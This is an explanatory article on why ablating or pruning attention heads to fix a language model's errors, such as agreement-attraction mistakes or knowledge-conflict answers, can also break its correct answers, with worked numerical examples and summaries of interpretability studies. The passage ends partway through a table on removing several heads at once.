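# Why removing attention heads to fix a language model's errors can damage its correct answers

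## Attention heads and what it means to remove one

An attention head is a small unit inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models. It copies information from earlier words of a text to the word the model is processing. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model still widely used in research, has 144 heads, and large models have thousands. Researchers can sometimes trace a model's mistake to a handful of heads, and the obvious next step is to switch those heads off. This can fix the mistake, but it can also break answers that the model used to get right, because the same heads also help the model on other inputs, or even on the input where it made the mistake.

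### From text to a prediction

A language model predicts what comes next in a text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, one of Meta's Llama models splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026).

The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds another vector to it. The running total at each token is called the residual stream. What one layer adds stays in the total unless a later layer cancels it.

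A layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads that work in parallel and are the only components that move information from one token to another. The second is the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, a feed-forward network that works on each token separately. Both parts read from the residual stream and add their output back to it.

After the last layer, a step called unembedding converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these logits into probabilities. The model makes such a prediction at every position in the text, using only that position and earlier ones. So it predicts the word after "cabinet" at the position of "cabinet".

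When a question has one right and one wrong answer, the margin measures which one the model prefers. It is the logit of the correct token minus the logit of the wrong one, so a positive margin means the model prefers the right answer.

### What one head computes

Write $x_j$ for the residual stream at token $j$ when it reaches the head. The head's output at token $i$ is

$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

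The matrix $W_V$ (the value matrix) extracts some information from each token. The attention weights $A_{ij}$ are positive and add up to one, and they set how much of each token's information goes into the mix. The output matrix $W_O$ then converts the mix into a vector that the head adds to the residual stream at token $i$. The weights come from a matching score between the two tokens:

$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

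Here $W_Q$ and $W_K$ (query and key) are two more learned matrices, and $d$ is the length of the vectors they produce.

$W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine which tokens the head attends to, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it writes when it attends to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this separation with a thought experiment that runs the model once to record all the attention weights, then runs it again with those weights frozen. In the simplified models the paper studies, which have no MLP layers, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens.

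They also show that the heads in a layer work independently and that their outputs are added together. Removing a head is therefore mechanically trivial, because it only takes one term out of a sum. The difficulties come from everything later in the model that uses that sum.

### A right and a wrong dependency

After the opening "The keys to the cabinet", the next word should be "are", not "is", because the subject is "keys". The model makes this prediction at "cabinet", so some component has to carry the information that the subject is plural from "keys" to "cabinet".

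Suppose a head attends from "cabinet" back to "keys" and writes a vector that raises "are" relative to "is". This is a right dependency, because the verb should depend on "keys". If the head instead attends mostly to "cabinet" and writes a vector that raises "is", the dependency is wrong, because that noun should not affect the verb. A head can create both kinds of dependency, since it divides its attention among tokens.

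People make the same mistake. Psycholinguists call it agreement attraction, and they call the intervening noun an attractor. *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (2023) uses sentences like "The key to the cabinets are" to study it in humans and in a model with a single attention head. In *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, Michaelov and Arnett (2025) tracked how it develops in small language models of 14 million to 410 million parameters. Early in training, accuracy on "are" rose sharply when the plural subject stood alone or was followed by another plural noun. It did not rise when a singular noun came between the subject and the verb, as in "The keys to the cabinet are." The models seem to have learned a rule of thumb about the nearest word before they learned anything like grammar. Accuracy improved in all the conditions later in training.

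Real heads roughly fit this division. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) describes some heads that attend strongly from the verb's position to the subject, and others that spread their attention over all the earlier words. The classification is tentative, and an attention pattern alone does not show that the model uses the head's output.

### Ways of removing a head

"Removing" covers several different operations.

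| Operation | What changes | What stays in place |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | The head's output becomes a vector of zeros | Every other component |
| Mean ablation | The output becomes its average over a set of texts | Whatever the head adds regardless of the input |
| Uniform attention | The head gives all available tokens equal weight | The value and output matrices, so the head still writes something |
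| Scaling | The output grows or shrinks by a fixed factor | Where the head looks, and the direction of what it writes |
| Pruning | The head leaves the model permanently | The remaining weights, unless further training changes them |

Zero ablation can do damage beyond removing the information a head carries. A head might add the same large vector on every input. That vector carries no information about the text, but later layers have adapted to its presence, so zeroing it could wreck the model. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) credits this argument to the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda and uses mean ablation for that reason. In its small model, trained on number sequences, replacing the output of first-layer heads with their average output raised the mean squared error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002.

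Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of harm. Deletion removes information that the model was using. Spoofing inserts a value that misleads later components, either by making the input resemble a different one or by producing a combination that never came up in training. To isolate deletion, they search for the constant replacement that does the least damage. They tested this on GPT-2 small, with sentences in which one of two named people gives something away and the model must name the recipient. For the median component, the best constant caused 11.1% as much loss as zero ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. So most of the apparent damage from zeroing a typical component came from spoofing. However, their loss measures distance from the original model's predictions, so correcting an error also counts as damage.

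The choice between zeroing and mean ablation can matter less for heads that a task depends on heavily. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that zeroing five selected heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 40.6%. Mean ablation of the same heads lowered it by 36.3%.

Uniform attention tests only whether it matters where the head attends. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, applied it to every head at once in small models that classify strings of brackets. Accuracy on familiar kinds of string fell by only 0.6% on average, but accuracy on unfamiliar kinds changed substantially, falling in some models and rising in others. A variant forces all of a head's attention onto one chosen token. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads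 Influence Model Behavior?*, used it to make four GPT-2 heads that normally attend from verbs to their subjects attend to a distractor noun instead.

Removing a head also changes the input to heads in later layers, which may then attend to different tokens. Researchers can keep those heads' attention patterns fixed by reusing the attention weights from a run of the intact model. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025) compared this method with ordinary zero ablation and found that the two gave similar results in the models it tested.

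Scaling by a factor near one is the gentlest operation (a factor of zero is zero ablation), but scaling can still have large effects. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, halved the output of a group of heads in a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model. The same change lowered the model's score on the AIME 2024 competition from 13.3% to 3.3% and raised its score on another benchmark, MATH, from 56% to 63%. AIME has only 30 problems, so the fall amounts to about three of them.

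### Measuring what a head does

Because the residual stream is a sum, the margin is a sum as well. Let $u$ be the unembedding vector for "are" minus the one for "is". Then, leaving aside a normalisation step that rescales the final vector,

$$\text{margin} = u \cdot x_{\text{final}} = u \cdot (\text{embedding}) + \sum_{\text{heads}} u \cdot h + \sum_{\text{MLP layers}} u \cdot m$$

where $h$ and $m$ are the outputs that the heads and MLP layers add at the last position. Each term is one component's direct contribution to the answer. Reading the terms off is direct logit attribution. With invented numbers: if the margin is +0.5 and one head contributes +0.8, everything else together contributes −0.3. Take the head away, hold the rest fixed, and the model switches to the wrong verb.

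The logit lens is a closely related method that applies the unembedding step to the whole residual stream partway through the model, to see which token scores highest at that layer. As Lincroft and colleagues point out, the model may not use the information this reveals, and later layers may replace the top-scoring token.

Direct attribution misses a head's effects through other components. A head might contribute nothing directly to "are" but supply a signal that a later head needs to locate "keys". Ablation measures both direct and indirect effects, because the rest of the model recomputes without the head. The result also includes any self-repair, in which later components compensate for the missing head, so the margin may fall by less than the head's direct contribution.

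The third tool, activation patching, replaces a component's output with its output from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend it over ablation in most situations because the experimenter chooses what differs between the runs. For the running example, one would:

1. Run the model on "The key to the cabinet" and save one head's output.
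2. Run it on "The keys to the cabinet", but insert the saved output in place of that head's own.
3. See how far the margin moves from "are" towards "is".

The prompts differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, so a large shift means that the head carries that information or something computed from it. A head that only signals that a verb should come next would produce no shift, although ablating it might do a lot of harm. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) uses such pairs to find the heads involved in subject-verb agreement in several languages.

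The direction of a patch determines what it tests. Inserting a head's output from the altered prompt into the normal run tests whether the head is necessary, and inserting its normal output into the altered run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. If either of two heads can do a job alone, the necessity test will miss both. Zhang and Nanda (2023) found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that conclusions could also depend on the metric and on how the prompt was altered.

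Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the difference between two logits (the margin), but they warn that it can mislead. When a model is confidently wrong, its margin is strongly negative. Any intervention that damages the model indiscriminately pushes its predictions towards a tie, which raises the margin. That can look like the start of a repair when the model has got worse at everything.

### The pruning results of 2019

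Two studies in 2019 made deleting heads look almost free.

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) zeroed heads one at a time in a trained English-to-French translation model, without retraining it. The encoder, the part that reads the source sentence, had 96 self-attention heads. Only eight made a statistically significant difference when removed individually, and four of those eight removals improved the translations. The intact model scored 36.05 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, and no single removal changed that score by more than 0.53.

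They then removed heads cumulatively, least important first. The translation model could lose 20% of its heads without noticeable harm, and BERT, a language model they had tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, could lose 40%. Performance dropped sharply when they removed more. Some layers were especially sensitive. Reducing the last layer that connects the encoder to the output side to a single head lowered the translation model's score by 13.56 BLEU points. Michel (2020), in a summary also titled *Are sixteen heads really better than one?*, put the upper limit at 60% of heads, depending on the task and the model.

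In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), Voita, Talbot and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each encoder head of an English-to-Russian model, added a penalty for open gates, and continued training the encoder while most of the gates closed. Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads this way lowered the BLEU score by only 0.15. The heads that survived longest had recognisable roles, such as attending to a neighbouring word or linking a verb to its subject. Some of them had tracked position and started to track syntax as other heads were removed. The small loss was therefore measured in a model that could adjust through further training, unlike a finished model in which someone zeroes a head.

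A head that causes a visible mistake is active on at least that input, so results for typical heads are a poor guide to the effect of removing it. This matters because removing heads is an appealing way to fix errors if most of them can be removed without harm. In the Llama experiment, removing five random heads lowered the GSM8K score by about 6%, while removing the five selected heads lowered it by 40.6%.

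Both 2019 studies also report average scores, which can hide gains and losses that cancel out. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and removing a head turns 40 wrong answers right and 40 right answers wrong. Accuracy stays at 80%, but the repair rate (the share of wrong answers that become right) is 20%, and the breakage rate (the share of right answers that become wrong) is 5%.

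## How one head comes to carry both right and wrong dependencies

Whether removing an attention head improves a model's accuracy depends on how often the head contributes to right answers, how often it contributes to wrong ones, and what the model would answer without it. An example with invented numbers illustrates this.

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 1,000 prompts, which fall into three groups:

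| Prompts | Margin from the rest of the model | Head adds | Margin with the head | Margin without it | Margin with the head scaled by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | +1 | +2 | +3 | +1 | +1.6 |
| 300 | −0.5 | +2 | +1.5 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| 100 | +0.5 | −1.5 | −1 | +0.5 | +0.05 |

With the head in place, the model answers 900 of 1,000 prompts correctly. On the 100 it gets wrong, the rest of the model favours the right answer, so removing the head corrects all of them. But on 300 of the prompts it gets right, the rest of the model favours the wrong answer, and the head's contribution outweighs it. Removing the head makes those 300 answers wrong, and accuracy falls from 90% to 70%.

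Someone who examined only the errors would miss this, because the head only does harm on those 100 prompts. A careful ablation experiment on the same prompts would confirm that harm.

Scaling the head down works better here than removing it. If $s$ is the scaling factor, the margin on the errors is $0.5 - 1.5s$, which is positive when $s$ is below 1/3. The margin on the 300 vulnerable prompts is $-0.5 + 2s$, which is positive when $s$ is above 1/4. A factor of 0.3 satisfies both conditions, so the model answers all 1,000 prompts correctly, but the margin on the 300 vulnerable prompts drops from 1.5 to only 0.1.

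If the −0.5 is changed to −0.8, accuracy with the full head is still 90%, but the 300 prompts now need a factor above 0.4 while the errors still need one below 1/3, so no factor gets both groups right. A factor between 1/3 and 0.4 gets both wrong, which leaves accuracy at 60%, lower than with the head removed.

### When scaling can fix everything

In general, let $r$ be the margin that the rest of the model gives on a prompt, and $h$ what the head adds. Scaling the head gives a margin of

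$$m(s) = r + s\,h$$

If $r$ and $h$ have opposite signs, the answer flips at $s = |r|/|h|$. Answers that the head rescues ($r$ negative, $h$ positive) are right above that point. Errors that the head causes ($r$ positive, $h$ negative) become right below it. So if the head causes every error, some factor between 0 and 1 fixes all of them and breaks nothing exactly when

$$\max_{\text{rescued answers}} \frac{|r|}{|h|} \;<\; \min_{\text{caused errors}} \frac{|r|}{|h|}$$

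This inequality is 1/4 < 1/3 in the first version of the example, but 0.4 < 1/3 in the second, which is false. Shrinking the head cannot repair errors where the rest of the model also favours the wrong answer.

Whether a head is safe to shrink depends on the ratio, not on the size of the head's contribution alone. A head can add a lot to many right answers and still be safe to shrink if the rest of the model is close to neutral on those prompts. But with thousands of different prompts, a single rescued answer with a high ratio is enough to rule out a perfect fix, so the practical question is how far the two sets of ratios overlap.

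All of this assumes that contributions add, so that $r$ stays the same when $s$ changes. In a real model $r$ changes too, because later components respond to the head's output, so the margin follows a curve instead of a straight line. The curve may cross zero at a different factor, or more than once, so one has to run the model at several factors to find where it crosses.

### How much breakage a repair can pay for

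Removal can still be worthwhile when it breaks some answers. Suppose a model gets a share $p$ of $N$ prompts wrong. Removing a head with repair rate $R$ turns $pRN$ wrong answers right. With breakage rate $B$, it turns $(1-p)BN$ right answers wrong. Accuracy rises only if the first number is larger, which means

$$B < \frac{pR}{1-p}$$

If a model is wrong 10% of the time and removing a head fixes half of those errors, the removal lowers overall accuracy once it breaks more than 5.6% (0.05/0.9) of the correct answers. In the worked example, the removal fixes every error, which raises that limit to 11.1%, but it breaks 33.3% of the correct answers.

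The limit gets tighter as the model gets better, because there are more right answers to break and fewer errors to repair. At an error rate of 1%, a removal that repairs half the errors must break fewer than about 0.5% of the right answers to raise accuracy. The rule counts every answer equally. If a newly broken answer does twice as much harm as an old error, the limit halves.

### Heads that carry the subject's number

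In subject-verb agreement, for example, researchers have found that a single head in some models is mainly responsible for carrying the subject's number (singular or plural) to the verb.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, patched the heads of one such model, Google's Gemma 2B. They used pairs of sentences that differed only in the subject's number, with a relative clause between the subject and the verb. One head in layer 13 had the largest effect on the margin. Its output separated singular from plural subjects along a single direction, and neurons in later MLP layers responded to that direction. One of these neurons promotes plural verbs when its activation is positive and singular verbs when negative.

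Adding the direction found in English sentences to the head's output on Spanish ones flipped the predicted verbs from singular to plural, and subtracting it flipped them the other way. Most of the direct contribution to the margin came from the MLP layers that follow the head. Scaling this head would therefore change $r$ as well as $sh$, and the simple condition above would not hold exactly.

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, found a similar head in Pythia-1b, an openly available model with 128 heads. Their sentences began like "The guard near the doctors", and the intact model's average margin was 3.48. They ran three tests on the head:

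- Replacing its output with an average lowered the margin to 1.15.
- Inserting its output from the sentence with the opposite subject number lowered the margin to −1.25, so on average the model switched to the wrong verb.
- Averaging out just one of the head's 256 output dimensions lowered the margin to 1.01, while averaging out the other 255 left it at 3.64.

Nearly all of this head's contribution to agreement therefore passes through one dimension. The head and 18 neurons together had a similar effect on 80 sentences from Wikipedia.

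Other models seem to divide dependencies among their heads differently. In GPT-2 small, *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021) found no consistent pattern of head effects across sentence structures when the subject's number changed. The upper-middle layers had most of the helpful effects and most of the harmful ones, though the paper says these may be noise. When Timkey and Linzen forced certain GPT-2 heads to attend to a distractor noun, the model still mostly favoured the true subject.

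### When a nearby noun misleads the model

It is much less clear what these heads do when the model makes an attraction error. Models are known to be prone to attraction. In *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*, von der Malsburg and Padó (2026) tested eleven models on sentences like "The slogan on the posters unsurprisingly were designed". Changing "poster" to "posters" made the ungrammatical "were" about five times as likely (a fall of 2.4 bits in surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability). With a plural subject and a singular distractor, the effect was only about 0.4 bits. In sentences with one kind of relative clause, the models disagreed with one another.

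The model predicts the verb at "unsurprisingly", and only attention heads move information between tokens. The result therefore implies that at least one head must have carried the grammatical number of "posters" there, directly or in steps, even though it should not affect the verb. The models' internals were not examined, so the head is unidentified, and several may be involved.

The wrong dependency also affected the model when it still favoured the right verb. With a singular subject and no misleading noun, the ungrammatical verb was on average 7.2 bits more surprising than the grammatical one. A plural distractor reduced that gap by about 2.3 bits, leaving a preference of about 4.9 bits for the right verb. The model makes an error when the distractor's effect exceeds the support for the right verb from the rest of the model.

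Pythia-1b provides the closest thing to direct evidence about a known number head in a model that makes attraction errors. At the end of training, it handled 94.8% of sentence pairs correctly, and Yao and colleagues note that the errors occurred when the distractor's number differed from the subject's. By the break-even rule, even a removal that fixed all these errors would have to break fewer than 5.5% of the correct pairs to improve overall accuracy. The fall in the average margin does not show how many answers would flip, but it is large enough to make staying below that limit look unlikely.

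The published tests don't settle whether the number head caused those errors. Yao and colleagues measured how much number information the head collected from each earlier position. The subject's position gave the most, the preposition's about half as much, and the distractor's almost nothing. But the two sentences in each pair differed only in the subject's number, so the test could detect information about the subject stored at the distractor's position but not the distractor's own number. A decisive experiment would keep the subject fixed, change the distractor from singular to plural, and patch the head's output between the two sentences.

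At least two explanations are possible, though both are inferences. The first is that the head mixes signals from the two nouns. Suppose its single dimension carries a "plural" signal equal to the attention it gives to plural nouns, and later neurons produce a plural verb when the signal exceeds 0.3. On "The guards near the doctor", attention of 0.6 to "guards" gives the right verb. On "The guard near the doctors", attention of 0.2 to "doctors" leaves the verb singular, but 0.4 wrongly makes it plural. The signal doesn't indicate which noun it came from, so setting the head's output to zero would fix this error but also make the verb in the first sentence wrong.

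Some findings fit this picture. The Gemma head attends broadly across the sentence, which would allow a distractor's number to affect its output. In Pythia-1b, the neurons that feed the number head respond strongly to plural subjects but respond to singular ones much as they do to words that are not nouns. If other models work similarly, a plural distractor would add a misleading signal, while a singular one would add very little. This is roughly the asymmetry that von der Malsburg and Padó measured, but they tested other models, so the evidence is only suggestive.

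The second possibility is that the head carries the right number and something else outweighs it. In the Pythia sentences, the distractor is the last word before the verb, so its number is already present at the position where the model predicts the verb. An MLP layer there could favour "were" after "doctors" without any attention head. In that case, $r$ is negative on the errors and $h$ is positive, and removing the head would make the errors worse.

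The Pythia head's training history gives only a weak hint of how it came to carry both right and wrong dependencies. Early in training, the model handled 99.0% of pairs correctly and relied mainly on two heads in layer 15, which took the number almost entirely from the subject's position. Later the layer-13 head took over and accuracy fell to 94.8%. The new head may not have caused the drop, because median accuracy also fell across ten training runs of a smaller Pythia model, from 96.9% to 91.7%, and four of those runs had the same leading head at both points.

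One simple rule could produce both right and wrong dependencies without any mixing of signals. *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (2025) studied a small transformer that converts sentences into logical notation, and proposed that it matches a verb with the nearest noun before it. An attention head could implement this rule, which gives the right noun in "The guard slept" and the wrong one in "The guard near the doctors slept". The transformer's errors were consistent with this rule, but they do not identify a head that follows it.

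### How many tasks one head serves

The head described so far performs one task, sometimes badly. A head can also contribute to several unrelated tasks, in which case removing it to fix an error in one task may break correct answers in another.

One way to look for this is to read a head's functions directly from its weights. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) combined each head's value and output matrices with the model's embedding and unembedding matrices. This gave a table of how strongly the head promotes each output token when it attends to a given input token. They checked the table against 20 relations, such as country to capital or verb to past tense, and counted a head as implementing a relation if the expected token was among its top-scoring outputs for at least 15% of the known pairs.

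The study's 20 relations fall into four categories: factual knowledge, language, translation and simple algorithms such as copying. Of the heads that implemented at least one relation, 38% in GPT-2 XL, 20% in two Pythia models and 11% in Llama-3.1 70B covered more than one category. These figures are probably too low, because the list has only 20 relations and the method cannot detect functions that do not map single tokens to single tokens. For every head that earlier studies had identified with a particular function, the method found additional functions.

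Elhelo and Geva also removed the heads that implement one relation and tested the model on other tasks. In Pythia 12B, removing the heads that turn adjectives into comparatives ("fast" to "faster") cut accuracy on that task from 91% to 20%, and accuracy on other tasks fell from 92% to 63%. Removing the country-to-capital heads cut accuracy on that task from 97% to zero but left the other tasks unharmed, so some functions can be removed without damaging others. But Elhelo and Geva chose comparison tasks whose heads overlapped little with the ones they removed, so the damage to arbitrary tasks could be greater.

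A count based on heads' behaviour was much higher. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained small networks to rewrite the output of each attention layer as a sum of a few recognisable patterns, called features. They inspected the ten features most closely tied to each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of heads serve at least two tasks. Deciding which features are related takes human judgement, and the researchers acknowledge that they may have missed some single-purpose heads.

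The result was checked by ablation for one head in layer 10. Its features suggested that it performed two tasks, copying digits from earlier in the text and completing the random-looking strings at the end of web addresses. On each task, removing this head did more damage than removing any other head in the layer. Someone who removed this head because it copied the wrong digit would also make the model worse at completing web addresses.

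The 90% and 11–38% figures differ mostly because the studies counted different things. Kissane and colleagues could count a head that tracks two kinds of grammatical context as having several tasks, while the same head could match none of Elhelo and Geva's 20 relations. It is also unclear how sharing changes with model size. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, states that each head performs more functions in larger models, but the shares that Elhelo and Geva measured mostly fall as models grow. That decline may partly reflect their method, since they used the same list of relations even as the number of heads rose.

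There is also evidence that some heads specialise. *Head Pursuit* (2025) describes each head's output with a small set of meaningful directions and reports specialised heads in Mistral-7B on trivia questions. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) lists many heads with known functions, including copying names and retrieving information from long texts. It notes that researchers found these functions in contexts they had defined in advance. A head that appears specialised on trivia questions may do something else when the model processes computer code.

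One computation can also span several heads. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a small four-layer model into simple pieces, so that only a few pieces matter on any given input. In the attention layer they studied most closely, every piece that determines where heads attend spanned multiple heads. Ablating one of these pieces sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to those tokens.

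If this is typical, removing one head removes part of several computations and leaves the rest of each one running. Bushnaq and colleagues use the term "attention-head superposition" only when a layer fits more computations into a group of heads than there are heads in the group. They point out that computations can be spread over heads without superposition.

### Why training produces shared heads

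Part of the reason is that heads are scarce. Language contains far more kinds of dependency than GPT-2 small has heads. The model has 144 heads to move everything it needs between tokens, and each can write to only 64 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026, *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*).

Sharing a head also causes little interference when the tasks rarely coincide. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) explains the general idea, called superposition. A network can store more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions, because only a few features are active at once. Similarly, a head that copies digits and completes web addresses seldom has to do both at the same token.

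Experiments on neurons show how far such compression can go. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) trained a layer of 1,024 ordinary neurons to imitate a layer of 8,192 neurons, few of which are active at a time. The smaller layer copied the larger one with a normalised error of 0.078, so it presumably uses many of its neurons for more than one purpose. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) cites earlier work which found that several features can also land on one neuron by chance at the start of training, and that further training then reinforces the overlap. Heads may well behave similarly, but these results concern neurons.

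Training can keep a head that causes errors because it works to lower the average loss, and a rule that is usually right lowers that loss a great deal. Michaelov and Arnett suggest that the last few words may be enough to predict grammatical text most of the time, because related words tend to be close together. A head that links a verb to the nearest noun would therefore be useful on most sentences, and training would strengthen it despite the exceptions.

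The worked example shows how strong this effect can be. If only the two candidate answers matter, the standard training loss on a prompt with margin $m$ is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$. With the head at full strength, the model makes 100 errors and its average loss is 0.22. With the head scaled by 0.3, the model makes no errors, but its average loss rises to 0.37 because it is barely confident on 400 prompts and less confident than before on the other 600. Training that could adjust only this head's strength would move away from the error-free setting and end up at a factor of about 1.2. Real training can also change the model's other parameters, so it can sometimes find a better solution, such as attending less to the distractor.

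## Heads whose effect reverses from one input to another

Some heads make the right answer more likely in one prompt and the wrong answer more likely in another, even when the question is the same. The clearest evidence comes from prompts that contradict something the model learned in training.

Suppose a prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict, because the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training, that the capital is Warsaw. The model's answer should not depend on the prompt's statement here, but it should when the prompt reports a real change since training, such as a new world champion.

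### Memory heads and context heads

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) proposed that different heads support the two answers. They paired countries with wrong capitals to make 62,992 prompts like the one about Poland. They used direct logit attribution to compare what each of the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4b added to the two cities' logits. They used the term "memory heads" for heads that favoured the learned city and "in-context heads" (later papers say "context heads") for heads that favoured the city in the prompt.

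The intact model gave the prompt's city 26% of the time and the learned city 43% of the time. When Yu and colleagues multiplied the value vectors of one memory head in layer 15 by −0.7, those figures became 86.2% and 4%. A negative factor does more than remove the head, because the head then suppresses the city it used to support. Amplifying the head had a smaller effect, raising the learned answers only to 50%.

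The same intervention failed on CounterFact, a dataset of facts from many fields. It caused the model to give both answers less often and other answers more often. One possible reason is that the head's weights mostly promote geographical words. Yu and colleagues also say that recalling capitals may not be the head's only function.

In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) found memory heads and context heads, which have opposite effects, in the middle and late layers of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They suggested that the two kinds may be mutually exclusive when the prompt conflicts with the model's memory. If so, deleting context heads would make the model rely on its memory, and deleting memory heads would make it follow the prompt.

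### Pruning one kind with PH3

Their method is called PH3, for "Pruning Head via PatH PatcHing". It scores a head's support for the prompt's answer in three runs:

1. Run the model on the conflicting prompt and record every head's output.
2. Replace the false capital with a placeholder for an unknown word, run the model again and record the outputs.
3. Run the original prompt with every head fixed at its output from step 1, except the head under test, which gets its output from step 2.

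The score measures how much the third run lowers the probability of the prompt's city relative to that of the learned city. Holding the other heads fixed keeps changes in their outputs from affecting the score. A similar procedure that hides the country measures how much the head supports the answer from memory. PH3 then zeroes the few per cent of heads that most reduce the model's reliance on the source the user wants, with the percentage tuned on 200 examples.

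On questions about capitals, PH3 raised the use of memory from 49.7% to 93.7% on average across eight models. When used to favor the prompt instead, it raised the use of the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%. Deleting the heads it found on capitals also changed answers about some other facts. In LLaMA2-7B, this raised the share of answers from memory on questions about official languages from 18.8% to 73.7%.

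Pruning also seemed to do damage. In OPT-1.3B, pruning meant to strengthen the prompt's influence cut the share of answers about continents that followed the prompt from 80.8% to 44.1%. The share that came from memory also fell, from 19.2% to 1.6%, so more than half of the answers matched neither. On general questions with retrieved passages, pruning 3% of heads raised recall by an average of 4.8 points across three models, while pruning 5% raised it by only 2.6. Jin and colleagues warn that the heads may have other functions, and they did not test how pruning affects the model's other abilities.

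### One head under three kinds of prompt

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested whether heads keep their roles when the form of the conflict changes. They covered six kinds of fact, including capitals, book authors and company headquarters, and wrote each fact into three types of prompt:

- **Clean:** an unfinished sentence, such as "The name of the capital city of France is".
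- **Substitution conflict:** the same unfinished sentence after one that gives the capital as Beijing.
- **Coherent conflict:** a short, fluent passage that presents Beijing as the heart of France, followed by the question.

The correct answer is Paris each time. Google's Gemma-2b got 94.1% of capitals right on clean prompts, 15.1% after a false sentence and 1.1% after a false passage. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) later compared the two kinds of conflict on 31 models, and the coherent passage made every model more likely to give the false answer.

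Li and colleagues first zeroed the attention module (all the heads in a layer), the MLP or both, one layer at a time. They used only countries whose capital Gemma knew. On clean prompts, nearly every removal lowered the probability of the correct answer. After a false sentence, some removals raised it and others lowered it, and after a false passage, nearly all of them raised it. Removing the attention module helped in all three conditions for only six of the 26 layers, removing the MLP for one, and removing both for none.

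Part of this pattern could appear even if no component changes its role. The correct answer's probability has little room to rise on clean prompts, where it starts high, and little room to fall after a false passage, where it starts near zero. Heimersheim and Nanda warned that indiscriminate damage can look like repair when a model is confidently wrong.

The results for single heads are more convincing. Li and colleagues identified the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the prompt's answer after a false sentence, then removed the same heads after a false passage. The table gives the changes in probability.

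| Head removed | False sentence: prompt's answer | False sentence: correct answer | False passage: prompt's answer | False passage: correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | −0.03 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | −0.04 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.08 | −0.17 | +0.09 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.13 | +0.07 |

The effects of the last two heads reverse from one input to another. Removing head 3 in layer 9 makes the correct answer more likely after a false passage but less likely after a false sentence. Deleting it to stop the model from repeating false passages would therefore make the model more likely to answer wrongly after a false sentence. General damage doesn't explain this well, because more than half of the probability lost by the prompt's false answer went to the correct answer.

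(The paper calls all four "context heads". By Yu and colleagues' definition, a head whose removal favours the prompt would be a memory head. With either name, the label fits the last two heads on only one type of prompt.)

These figures come from one model and one kind of fact. Still, *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick, 2026) found a similar dependence on the input in models that handle both text and images. When a prompt contradicted what Ministral-3-8B had learned about who made an artwork, the model gave the learned artist in 26% of cases if the prompt named the work and in 75% if it showed a picture. The experiments suggest that attention to the false text normally suppresses the MLP layers that recall the fact. With a picture, the model identifies the artwork too late for this to happen. Ablating those layers therefore shifted the answers about pictures much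 more than those about named works.

### Why ten helpful removals did worse than three

Li and colleagues also ranked Gemma's heads by how much removing each one raised the probability of the correct answer after a false passage. Then they removed several at once, on prompts they had not used for the ranking:

| Heads removed | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| None | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.12 |
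| 3 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.14 |

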